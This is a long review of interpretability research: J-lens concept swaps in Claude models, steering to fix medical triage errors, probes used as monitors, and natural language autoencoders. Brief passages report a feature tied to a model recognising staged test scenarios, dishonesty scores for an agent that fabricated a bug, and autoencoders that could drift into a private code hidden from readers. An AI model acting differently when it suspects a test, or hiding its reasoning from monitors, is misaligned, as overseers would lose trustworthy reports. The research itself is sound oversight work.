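Most of the edits described so far targeted something a reader could find in the output, such as a topic, a tone or a label. An unspoken step in the model's reasoning is harder to target. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. If someone replaces the spider concept with the ant concept partway through the model's computation and the model answers 6 instead of 8, later layers have probably used the new concept in the way its name suggests.

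In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Anthropic's Claude models. They found the concepts with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which links words to directions. Shone and Dunlap used the same method to help choose neurons. The paper's title refers to a theory of consciousness from neuroscience, but the experiments on reasoning don't depend on that theory.

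### What an activation disposes the model to write

To build the lens, the researchers measure how a tiny change to an activation at one layer would change the model's final activations, from which it computes its next words. The Jacobian is the table of these effects, with an entry for every pair of numbers in the earlier and the final activation. A Jacobian from a single text mixes a general tendency to make the model say a word with whatever that text happens to need. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over 1,000 texts, and over the effects of each token t on its own position and every later position t′:

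J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), with t′ ≥ t

Each layer has its own J. Multiplying an activation by J stands in for all the remaining layers, and the model's usual output weights W then give a score for every token:

readout = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before its output weights. Apart from that rescaling, the score for a token y is the dot product of the activation with a fixed direction:

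v(y) = Jᵀ W(y)

Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. These directions are the J-lens vectors. Each one is already labeled with a token, so nobody has to name it from example texts, as they would an SAE feature.

According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the averaging tends to favour directions whose effects grow or persist through the network and are similar across positions and texts. Effects that differ from text to text partly cancel out, so the lens could easily miss a concept that the model uses only in one narrow setting.

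### Exchanging two concepts

To swap two concepts, the researchers put their J-lens vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V and work out how much of each the activation contains. They then exchange the two amounts:

c = V†h

h (new) = h + V(c with its entries exchanged − c)

V† is the pseudoinverse of V, which finds the mixture of the two vectors that comes closest to the activation. For an invented example, let "spider" have the vector (1, 0, 0) and "ant" the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let the activation be (3.3, 0.4, 2). This equals 3 spiders, half an ant and a remainder of (0, 0, 2):

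| | Spider coordinate | Ant coordinate | Activation | Score for "spider" | Score for "ant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 0.5 | (3.3, 0.4, 2) | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| After | 0.5 | 3 | (2.3, 2.4, 2) | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The two vectors overlap, so "ant" scores 2.3 before the swap even though its coordinate is only 0.5. The pseudoinverse corrects for this overlap.

The remainder stays the same because it is perpendicular to both vectors. A third concept, such as "insect", could still change if its direction overlaps with either of them. The swap reuses amounts already in the activation, which helps it stay within the range Madsen and colleagues require for a valid edit. However, a strong "ant" is unusual in a sentence about webs. In the reasoning experiments, the researchers swap at every token and across a band of layers, which makes it harder for later layers to restore the original concept.

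### From eight legs to six

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, "spider" appeared in the readout at the middle layers. Swapping it for "ant" changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6.

A second example involves planning. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, before the model had written any of it. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the ending became "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme. This is slightly weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because "morning" goes well with "light" anyway, and a general push towards words about light might also have favoured it.

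That explanation doesn't work for a third example, where the answer is a single letter. The model read a record of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and learned that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. It then had to decide whether to repeat the choice. The lens showed words like "repeat" after the happy outcome and "switch" after the sad one. Exchanging these concepts changed the answer from A to B in the first case and from B to A in the second.

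### Fifty questions with a hidden step

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the spider test on 50 two-step factual questions, each time replacing the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The answer that fits the new concept became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A random disturbance might make the answer wrong, but it would seldom produce the specific answer that the new concept implies.

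The swap could still work without a second step of reasoning if the vector for "spider" contains a little of "8" and the vector for "ant" a little of "6", because exchanging them would also exchange the answers. To test this, the researchers compared swapping the hidden concepts with swapping the answers directly, over different ranges of layers. If swapping the concepts worked only because it also swapped the answers, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the concepts took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8".

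Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team, considers a related alternative in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" to get Paris, without identifying France as a separate step. If so, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well in the middle layers. Nanda thinks this is unlikely because swapping the hidden concept worked better than swapping the answer in those layers of Claude. But when Nanda replicated the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts. The timing control therefore doesn't rule out the alternative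 for every question or model.

An arithmetic example gives stronger evidence that the model goes on to calculate with the edited step. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", Sonnet 4.5's lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept at a time:

| Swap | New top answer | Calculation that gives it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 21 × 2 + 7 |
| 42 for 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 for 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
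| "doubled" for "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

Inserting 63 led to different answers depending on which step it replaced. An edit that only promoted numbers associated with 63 would not do this.

In the same example, swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen in a form that the J-lens doesn't capture. In their commentary, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier Anthropic work that may be related, in which a model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them.

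### The part of a concept that changes the answer

These swaps show that J-lens vectors can change a step, but other directions for the same concept might work equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues derived directions without the lens. For each hidden concept, they averaged activations over prompts that imply it in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. This is close to the difference in means used for ordinary steering.

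They then split each direction in two. One part was the best mixture they could find of 25 J-lens vectors with no negative weights, which typically explained only 10–15% of the direction's variance. The other part was everything left over. On 90 two-step prompts, they swapped each part separately:

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
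| J-lens part of the derived direction | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The remainder makes up most of the direction but has less than half the effect. Most of that effect disappears when later layers can't change the J-lens coordinates, so the remainder seems to work mainly by causing those layers to rewrite the concept in a form the lens can read. This suggests that much of a difference-in-means steering vector may have little effect on the reasoning it is meant to change.

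The last row doesn't rule out that the remainder has an effect by itself. Holding the J-lens coordinates fixed leaves the original concept, say China, in place, and it may outweigh an edited remainder that stands for France. Repeating the test with the original concept removed from those coordinates would show whether the remainder has no effect or is only being outweighed.

### One swap in sixteen kinds of question

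If later layers share one representation of France, a single edit should change the answers to many questions. Gurnee and colleagues made the same edit on several prompts, replacing the model's representation of France with that of China. The model then gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese and the continent as Asia. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, Anthropic adds that the currency became the yuan, and argues that the answers could change together only because they all draw on one shared representation. With separate copies of "France", the edit should have changed at most one answer.

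This is a reasonable argument for France, but results for other concepts varied enormously. The full experiment covered four categories with four kinds of question each, and twelve swaps for each kind:

| Category | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |
| All | 76 of 192 |

Swaps between months succeeded more often than swaps between animals. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, but the answer that fitted the new concept often appeared further down its list of likely words.

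Doubling the strength raised the total from 76 to 101. In the invented example, subtracting and adding twice as much would move the spider coordinate from 3 to −2 and the ant coordinate from 0.5 to 5.5. It is harder to argue that such edits are valid. Nanda also expects imprecise directions to cause more trouble when people intervene on a model than when they only read it. Removing an imprecise direction leaves some of the concept behind, and increasing the strength to compensate also increases the error.

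Whether a swap worked depended largely on how closely the original activation lined up with the vector of the concept to be replaced. Countries lined up best and number words worst. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for words like "seven". A swap will probably fail if the original concept barely appears in the readout, so someone planning one can check the readout first.

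### Concepts longer than one token

The lens has a vector for each token, so a concept whose name takes several tokens has no vector of its own. Barez and colleagues point out that if the readout contains only "photo", a reader can't tell whether it refers to photoperiodism or some other word. Interventions have the same problem, since swapping the vectors for the opening fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" doesn't exchange the composers.

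Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve this with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude wrote passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear. The researchers averaged the activations at that point to get μ(w), and computed:

t(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ(w) − μ)

Here μ is the average over all words, Σ describes how the activations vary together, and the small term λI keeps the calculation stable. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping Tchaikovsky's template for Beethoven's changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". On a larger set of questions, the success rate of swaps using J-lens vectors fell sharply as the hidden concept's name got longer, while swaps using templates worked about equally well at every length.

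The templates lack some of the J-lens's advantages. They are derived from examples of what the model is about to say, much like the best steering vectors in Ye and colleagues' experiments, rather than from measured effects on the output. Their readouts also sometimes show the answer too soon, in early layers, and each template takes a few hundred runs of the model to build.

### When the model ignores the swap

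A concept can be readable and still have no role in the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language, then swapped the language concept at the tokens of the question. With Spanish swapped for French, the results were:

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
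| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway through | Yes | Yes |

The pattern held across eight passages, even though the language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in every kind of task. Someone who saw "Spanish" there and replaced it would therefore change the model's statements about the language but not the language of its output.

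Because the researchers edited only the question, the model could still have used "Spanish" from the unedited passage when it continued the text. A second experiment avoids this problem by editing every token. The model had to continue text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters each line contains. No numbers appeared in the readout during this task, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't change where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model evidently has the count in all three cases but uses the J-lens form only when it has to report the count or do something further with it.

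The same concept can play different roles at different layers. In another experiment, the model read a sentence that hinted at France and was asked either to name that country or to name a different one. Removing "France" from the late layers made the model less likely to say it in both tasks. Removing it from earlier middle layers barely affected the first task, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. The model apparently uses the earlier representation to avoid the word, so removing it to stop the model from mentioning France could have the opposite effect.

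Gurnee and colleagues call tasks unaffected by the swap "automatic", and suggest that a model uses J-lens concepts when it has to pass an intermediate result to the operation the prompt requires. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks are automatic. The lens also doesn't show how the concepts in a readout, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", relate to one another, and the researchers can't make sense of some readouts at all.

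### Other lenses and SAE features

An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's output weights directly to an earlier activation, leaving out J. It works fairly well in late layers. The tuned lens trains a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. That training is a drawback for finding hidden steps. On one question that required identifying Mars before giving its colour, the tuned lens showed "red" from an early layer onwards and mostly missed "Mars".

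Across six kinds of task with known hidden steps, the J-lens recovered more of those steps than either alternative, though it was only modestly better than the logit lens on two-step questions. Its advantage was clearer in interventions. Removing J-lens directions disturbed the answers to two-step questions about twice as much as removing the alternatives' directions, and swaps along J-lens directions succeeded more often in all three Claude models. The J-lens was the worst of the three methods at predicting the next word, so next-word accuracy is a poor way to choose directions for changing a model's reasoning.

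At most about 15% of SAE features lined up well with J-lens vectors, after the researchers excluded features that mainly promote the next word. Many of the others recorded details such as the loop variable in a piece of code. The J-lens can still help researchers name SAE features. One feature was most active on technical prose about subjects such as neutron capture, but its J-lens readout was "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". When the researchers suppressed this feature in a staged scenario, the number of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 28 to 10 out of 50, which supports the J-lens readout over the label "technical prose".

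Gurnee and colleagues don't report swapping SAE features on the two-step questions, so their results can't show which method changes reasoning more reliably. Some SAE features might work better than J-lens vectors, because in the earlier middle layers, MLPs amplified the features that lined up best with the J-lens even more than they amplified the J-lens vectors themselves. The researchers suggest that these features may be closer to the directions the model uses, since they aren't limited to single tokens.

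### Tests on open models

Anthropic released code for the lens, and Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting models, has published lenses for dozens of open models. *J-Space* (2026), a walk-through on Hugging Face, reproduces the readout but not the swap, using a similar spider prompt on Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. With the J-lens, "spiders" ranked first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

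Two other studies steer open models with J-lens vectors. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) computed lenses for 45 language and vision models and found that a rotation roughly aligns one model's vectors with another's. They took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" vectors in the text-only model Llama-3.1-8B, rotated it, and added it to a vision model's activations for a photo of a dog. The vision model then identified an elephant. This is good evidence that different models arrange these directions in similar ways, but the experiment only changes what the model names and doesn't test whether a later step of reasoning would change too.

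Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, increased the steering strength until a model's answer changed. They steered both toward and away from the token that most often ranked first in the readout, and tested three open models on five sets of questions. For every model and question set, correct answers took stronger steering to change, on average, than wrong ones. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers changed at an average steering strength of 12.7% of the activation's length, and its wrong answers at 4.3%. A swap may therefore fail on one question and succeed on another partly because some answers take stronger steering to change, though nobody has tested this for hidden steps.

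Nanda's replication on Qwen is the closest of these to the original reasoning experiments.

### The equivalent test for predicted concepts

The Claude results show that a model can use a nameable direction as a step in its reasoning without being specially trained to predict concepts. Concepts learned through such training may not work the same way. Neither Tack and colleagues nor Guide Labs reports swapping an unspoken predicted concept and checking whether the model's conclusion changes to match.

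Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives some reason to think that training can put concepts where a model will use them. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when interrupted during a task and asked for them. They then tested it without interruptions on tasks where an agent had fabricated a software bug. The trained model scored 0.07 for dishonesty, down from 0.25 before the training. Removing 176 J-lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the original model. On a second benchmark, the same kind of removal reversed only part of the improvement. So training a model to express a concept can change how it behaves when it doesn't express it. CoCoMix and Steerling-8B have different training targets, however, so each needs its own test.

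In CoCoMix, a researcher could swap the logits for "spider" and "ant" just before the model compresses them into its inserted vector. The ordinary token activations would still contain the original concept, whereas a J-lens swap edits those activations directly. If the answer stayed at 8, the later layers might not be using the inserted vector, or the unedited activations might be outweighing it. Repeating the swap while also removing "spider" from the token activations would help distinguish these explanations, provided the model could already answer such questions.

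In Steerling, an edit has to come before the final sum to change the reasoning behind the word being predicted. If swapping "spider" and "ant" in the sum changed the answer from 8 to 6, that would be because the two concept directions themselves promote those numbers, which is what the timing control was designed to detect. A better test would subtract one concept's direction and add the other's in the middle layers, then compare the result with swapping the answers at the same depth.

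## Correcting a model's mistakes by steering

Most of the swaps in Claude turned a right answer into one that fit a different premise. Correcting mistakes is harder, because nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. The edit has to run on every case, so it can also make some right answers wrong.

In *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues tested whether steering could correct a model's mistakes in medical triage, where a missed emergency can do serious harm. The best targeted edit corrected about a quarter of the misses, even though a probe could distinguish dangerous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly. They conclude that reading a model's internal state doesn't yet give people a reliable way to fix its errors. That is probably right for the edits they tried, but the study provides much less evidence about which steering method is best.

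### The triage task

The researchers used 400 short patient cases. A physician wrote half of them, of which 132 described hazards, such as drug interactions and severe allergic reactions, and 68 were benign. The other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Only 12 of these described hazards, and 188 were benign. Three physicians agreed on the correct labels.

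The prompt gave the model the role of a triage assistant and presented the message as one passed on by a care coordinator. The task was to determine whether the message contained a clinical hazard and what to do about it. The model answered in free text, and a program searched the answer for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor", counting any match as a detection.

Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 benign cases (16%). Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' concept-bottleneck model, detected 51 hazards (35%) and wrongly flagged 78 benign cases (30%). This was barely better than chance, and it is hard to correct a model's judgement on a task it can hardly do. At the time, Guide Labs had released only a base model, which hadn't been instruction-tuned and may have been bad at following the prompt.

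### Misses corrected and detections lost

For each intervention, Basu and colleagues counted how many missed hazards the model now detected and how many earlier detections it lost.

In Steerling, the researchers picked the 20 concepts for each case whose strengths differed most between detected and missed hazards of the same type, leaving the case under test out of the comparison. They fixed the strengths of these concepts at every token, trying five values from 0 to 1 as well as high values taken from the detected hazards.

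In Qwen, they trained an SAE on the middle layer and clamped the 20 features most associated with hazards. They also computed the difference in mean activations between detected and missed hazards and added it at the last token, at layer 22 and at layer 23, where their best probe was. They call this activation patching at layer 22 and call the layer 23 direction a "truthfulness separator vector", but the method is the same.

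| Model | Intervention | Misses corrected | Detections lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling | Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling | Hazard concepts set to high observed values | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
| Steerling | Random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen | SAE features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen | Layer 22 direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
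| Qwen | Layer 23 direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen | Layer 23 direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Qwen | Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen | Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

The Steerling rows cover only the hazards that the physician wrote.

### Why random concepts did as well

In the first row, the best of the five fixed strengths was zero. This is odd, because turning "hazard" concepts off shouldn't help a model notice hazards. Random concepts did about as well, which suggests that the corrections had little to do with what the concepts mean.

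Much of the change may be due to chance. In the baseline run, the models chose each word at random in proportion to its probability (a temperature of 1.0). Basu and colleagues say they switched to always choosing the most likely word for the two difference-in-means experiments, but not for Steerling. When words are chosen at random, a tiny change in the probabilities can lead to a completely different answer.

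If Steerling had a 36% chance of flagging each physician-written hazard on every run, a second run without steering would "correct" about 30 of the 85 misses and "lose" about 30 of the 47 detections. Steering with random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29. Real cases aren't this uniform, since Steerling detected seven of nine paediatric emergencies and none of ten problems with medication lists, so a real rerun would probably change fewer answers. But without one, we can't tell how many of the changes the steering caused.

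The researchers' choice of concepts also weakens the test. They ranked concepts by the absolute size of the difference, so some could have been stronger in the missed cases, and setting all 20 to one value would push those the wrong way. On average, the chosen concepts were also only slightly stronger in detected hazards (0.053) than in missed ones (0.051). The researchers didn't choose any concepts by name, though Steerling's library has one called "Risk and Danger" that would be an obvious one to try.

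Basu and colleagues blame the concept layer. They found that 99.92% of concept strengths were below 0.01 and infer that the concepts contribute almost nothing. However, the other 0.08% of the 33,732 concepts is still about 27 concepts, and Steerling uses only its 32 strongest named concepts, so almost all of the layer will always be inactive. An engineer's trial of the same software supports their explanation better. In *Can You See What's Inside?*, Morishige (2026) found that named concepts accounted for only 7–18% of the contribution at each token in one test sentence, and that discovered concepts made up most of the rest. Editing only the named concepts may therefore have a limited effect.

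### Whether Steerling had been trained to respond

Steerling steered poorly until Madsen and colleagues trained it to respond to injected concepts, so it matters whether Basu and colleagues tested it before or after that training. They probably tested the later version. Guide Labs described the weights it released in February 2026 as trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, which matches the 1.2 trillion of the main run plus the 150 billion of mid-training. The software's documentation, Guide Labs' *Steerling*, also lists Dolmino Mix, a data source used in mid-training but not in the main run. However, Guide Labs didn't mention the steering phases in its announcement, so this isn't certain.

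Even if the model had this training, the study used a different kind of edit from the one the training covered. Madsen and colleagues inject a concept's direction before the final sum and adjust the strength so that every concept has the same peak effect on the logits. Basu and colleagues instead overrode the concept strengths in the sum itself, which can't change how the model has already processed the patient's message.

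The study's steering strengths may also have been too low. The documentation's examples use 2 to amplify a concept and −1 to suppress it, while the study's fixed strengths went no higher than 1. When Morishige set the concept for landlord and tenant law to 2, advice on choosing an apartment turned into text about evictions. At 3 or more, the output became repeated words. This shows that steering can change the topic, but not that it can make a model decide a message needs urgent action, because the topic is medical whether or not the patient is in danger.

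### An SAE that changed nothing

Basu and colleagues found no ready-made SAE for their Qwen model, so they trained one on the 400 cases. That gave them 62,662 activations for 16,384 features, or fewer than four per feature. Korznikov and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million tokens.

About 1,455 features, or 9% of the dictionary, were active at each token, which is far less sparse than the roughly 0.2% in the SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained. After correction for multiple testing, 3,695 features, nearly a quarter of the dictionary, were still significantly associated with hazards, so clamping 20 features leaves most of the information about hazards in place. The researchers also chose the features to clamp by how well they marked hazards, but Wang and colleagues had found that choosing features by their effect on the output works much better.

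None of this explains why clamping hazard features, doubling their strength and clamping random features all left every detection and every miss unchanged. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But adding a random direction at strength 1 changed 14 of the same model's 144 classifications. Their method also rebuilds the activation through the SAE, and with an SAE this poor, the rebuilding error alone should have changed a few answers. A software fault that kept the edit from reaching the model would also leave every answer unchanged. They could have ruled that out by raising the strength until the text broke down.

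### More detections or more alarms

Steering with the layer 23 direction at strength 10 gave the best result in the study, raising the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80. That was the highest strength tested, so a higher one might have done better. The choice of direction seems to matter, since at strength 5 this direction produced a net gain of 10 detections, while a random direction produced a net loss of 6. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test the random direction at strength 10.

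The study doesn't report how steering affected the 256 benign cases. A model that told every patient to call an ambulance would correct all its misses and lose no detections. Suppose the steering also made Qwen flag 24% of the benign cases it had previously left unflagged, the same rate at which it corrected misses, and drop 6% of its false alarms. Qwen would then flag 56% of hazards and 35% of benign cases, compared with 45% and 16% before. It would detect more hazards but be worse at telling them apart from harmless messages. Yuan and Vlachos found a similar effect with a vector that seemed to repair a model's logic but mostly pushed it towards one label.

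The researchers also computed both directions from the same 144 hazards on which they tested them, so the gains might shrink on new patients.

The keyword search can also miss suitable advice, as the paper acknowledges. An answer addressed to a care coordinator might say "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which wasn't on the list. A broader search raised Qwen's detections from 65 to 105, so at least 40 of the 79 "misses" probably contained suitable advice. Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias their estimates, because they scored the steered and unsteered answers with the same search. But they built the steering directions from the difference between answers that matched the list and answers that didn't. These directions may partly encode phrasing, so steering could change "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor" and be counted as a correction.

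### What the probe could read

The probe's score is the main evidence that Qwen had the information it needed. Basu and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in each input and trained the probe, a logistic regression, to separate hazards from benign cases. They tested it only on cases left out of training. At layer 23 it reached an AUC of 0.982, which means that when a hazard was paired with a benign case, it scored the hazard higher about 98% of the time.

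The paper subtracts Qwen's 45% detection rate from the probe's 98% AUROC and reports a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behaviour. But AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases across all thresholds, while the detection rate applies to a single threshold and ignores false alarms. Accuracy is a fairer comparison, and there the probe reaches 96% and Qwen 70%, a gap of 26 points.

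Part of that gap may come from how the cases were collected. The physician wrote 92% of the hazards, while 73% of the benign cases were real messages. Invented cases and real messages probably differ in length, spelling and tone. A classifier that used only the source of each case would reach an AUROC of about 0.83 and an accuracy of 80%. The probe did better, so it must have used other information too, but we don't know how much of its score depends on the source.

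It did nearly as well at the earliest layer, with an AUROC of 0.964. Activations that early, averaged over a whole message, probably reveal little more than which words it contains. The high score suggests that hazards and benign cases use different vocabulary, and it would be possible even if the model had not recognized that anyone was in danger.

The probe also had an advantage over Qwen because it trained on hundreds of labelled cases and could learn what the physicians counted as a hazard. Qwen's prompt never explained that their list included privacy concerns and failure to take prescriptions, which together made up 37 of the 132 hazards in the physician set. A good answer to a privacy complaint needn't mention a doctor. Giving Qwen a few labelled examples in the prompt would show how much of the gap comes from it not knowing the physicians' definition.

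Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. If this works on real messages, it makes more sense than steering, because people can use the probe's correct answer without changing the model's. Only 12 of the real messages in the study were hazards, which is too few to tell whether it would work.

### A fair comparison

The table doesn't show which method works best, because concept steering was tested on a weak base model and the other methods on a stronger, instruction-tuned one. As with steering towards topics, a fair test would run every method on Steerling, including an SAE trained on Steerling's own activations. The instruction-tuned version would suit this test if it could do the task clearly better than chance.

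The cases would need to come in pairs from the same source, alike except for the danger. For example, a patient could ask about taking ibuprofen for a headache, with and without mentioning a blood thinner. The researchers would choose every concept, feature, direction and strength using one set of pairs and test them on another. Physicians would replace the keyword search and score the advice without knowing which answers came from a steered model.

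The researchers should run each case several times without steering, with the same decoding settings, to measure how often answers change by chance. They could then compare the methods with each other and with a prompt that asks the model to look carefully for danger, all at equal false-alarm rates. Basu and colleagues tried such a prompt on Steerling but don't report trying it on Qwen, where it might have been the easiest way to catch more hazards.

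## Reading a model's state and checking the reading

A monitor like the probe that Basu and colleagues proposed can't make a good answer worse, but its errors are harder to notice than steering errors. Steering produces text that a person can judge, whereas a monitor produces a score or a description that someone has to check separately.

A probe scores one property that somebody chose in advance. Newer methods produce descriptions of an activation in ordinary sentences or answers to questions about it, and people can also ask the model itself. The resulting text can reveal things nobody thought to look for, but a language model writes it and can produce something plausible whether or not the activation supports it.

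### Probes as alarms

To use a probe as an alarm, someone has to pick a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real cases and raises more false alarms. A probe's AUC doesn't show how well the probe works at the chosen threshold.

Suppose a health service receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 describe emergencies. The table compares two probes. One has an AUC of 0.98, about what the triage probe reached on held-out cases. The other has an AUC of 0.81, the average for difference-in-means directions on unseen benchmarks in *RepBench*. The figures assume that scores for emergencies and for other messages follow bell curves of the same width.

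| AUC | False-alarm rate | Emergencies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1% | 72 | 999 | 7% |
| 0.98 | 0.1% | 43 | 100 | 30% |
| 0.81 | 1% | 14 | 999 | 1% |
| 0.81 | 0.1% | 3 | 100 | 3% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the better probe raises about 14 false alarms for every emergency it catches, because emergencies are rare. On a test set with 100 emergencies and 100 other messages, the same probe at the same threshold would look excellent, catching 72 emergencies and raising one false alarm.

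A small test set also can't show whether a probe's false-alarm rate is as low as 0.1%. Basu and colleagues had 256 benign cases. A probe with a 0.1% rate would most likely raise no false alarms on them, but a probe with a rate several times higher might also raise none.

New data can cause two problems. The scores of the two groups may overlap more, which lowers the AUC, as in the bottom half of the table. Or all the scores may shift together. If patients start writing their messages with a chatbot that makes them sound more clinical, benign messages could score higher and the false-alarm rate could rise from 1% to 5%, or about 5,000 false alarms a day. The AUC might not change, because emergencies would still rank above the rest.

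A detector may even track something different on new data. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence followed their true accuracy. In other domains, it followed how consistently they gave the same answer. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is consistent, so its confidence would be high even though it is wrong. These models reported their own confidence, without a separate probe, but a probe could fail in the same way, because training rewards any signal that predicts the label on the training data, and consistency often predicts it.

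### Describing an activation in words

A probe can find only the properties it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a method that doesn't require choosing properties in advance. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but compresses the activation into a passage of English instead of a list of feature strengths.

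A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study, called the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Each training step works as follows:

1. The researchers take an activation h from a middle-to-late layer and insert it into the verbalizer's prompt, in place of one token's embedding. The verbalizer writes a description of it, usually four or five short passages.
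2. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description without seeing h. A final linear step turns its last activation into a guess ĥ.
3. The rebuilding error is |h − ĥ|². Gradient descent adjusts the reconstructor to make the error smaller.
4. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller errors more likely.

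The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained, where h̄ is the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − (average |h − ĥ|²) / (average |h − h̄|²)

Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect rebuilding would score 1. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Training from scratch was unstable because an ordinary model has never received one of its own later activations as input and responds with nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a model would be "thinking about" there. They then trained both copies on these summaries and the matching activations, which brought the variance explained to 0.3–0.4 before reinforcement learning began. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model also helped keep the descriptions readable.

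The rebuilding error doesn't measure whether a description is true, or even whether it is in English. The two copies could therefore develop a private code, and some early runs without the initial examples began producing garbled text while rebuilding improved. To check the finished NLAs for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order or translated them into French. Rebuilding got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

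### How much the descriptions reveal

There is no known correct description of an activation to compare an NLA's description against, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which they could work out beforehand what information the activation probably contained. They then checked whether someone could recover that information from the description. Scores rose during training for NLAs on all three Claude models they tested.

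Some gains were small. On a classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%, so it could already do most of this task early in training. The researchers also note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests are good for comparing NLAs with each other, but they can't show that reading activations reveals anything a careful reader of the text would miss.

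The descriptions also contain many inventions. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage didn't mention. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the input text and check them. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. Three patterns can help a reader judge a claim:

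- Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations.
- True claims were more likely than false ones to reappear in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.
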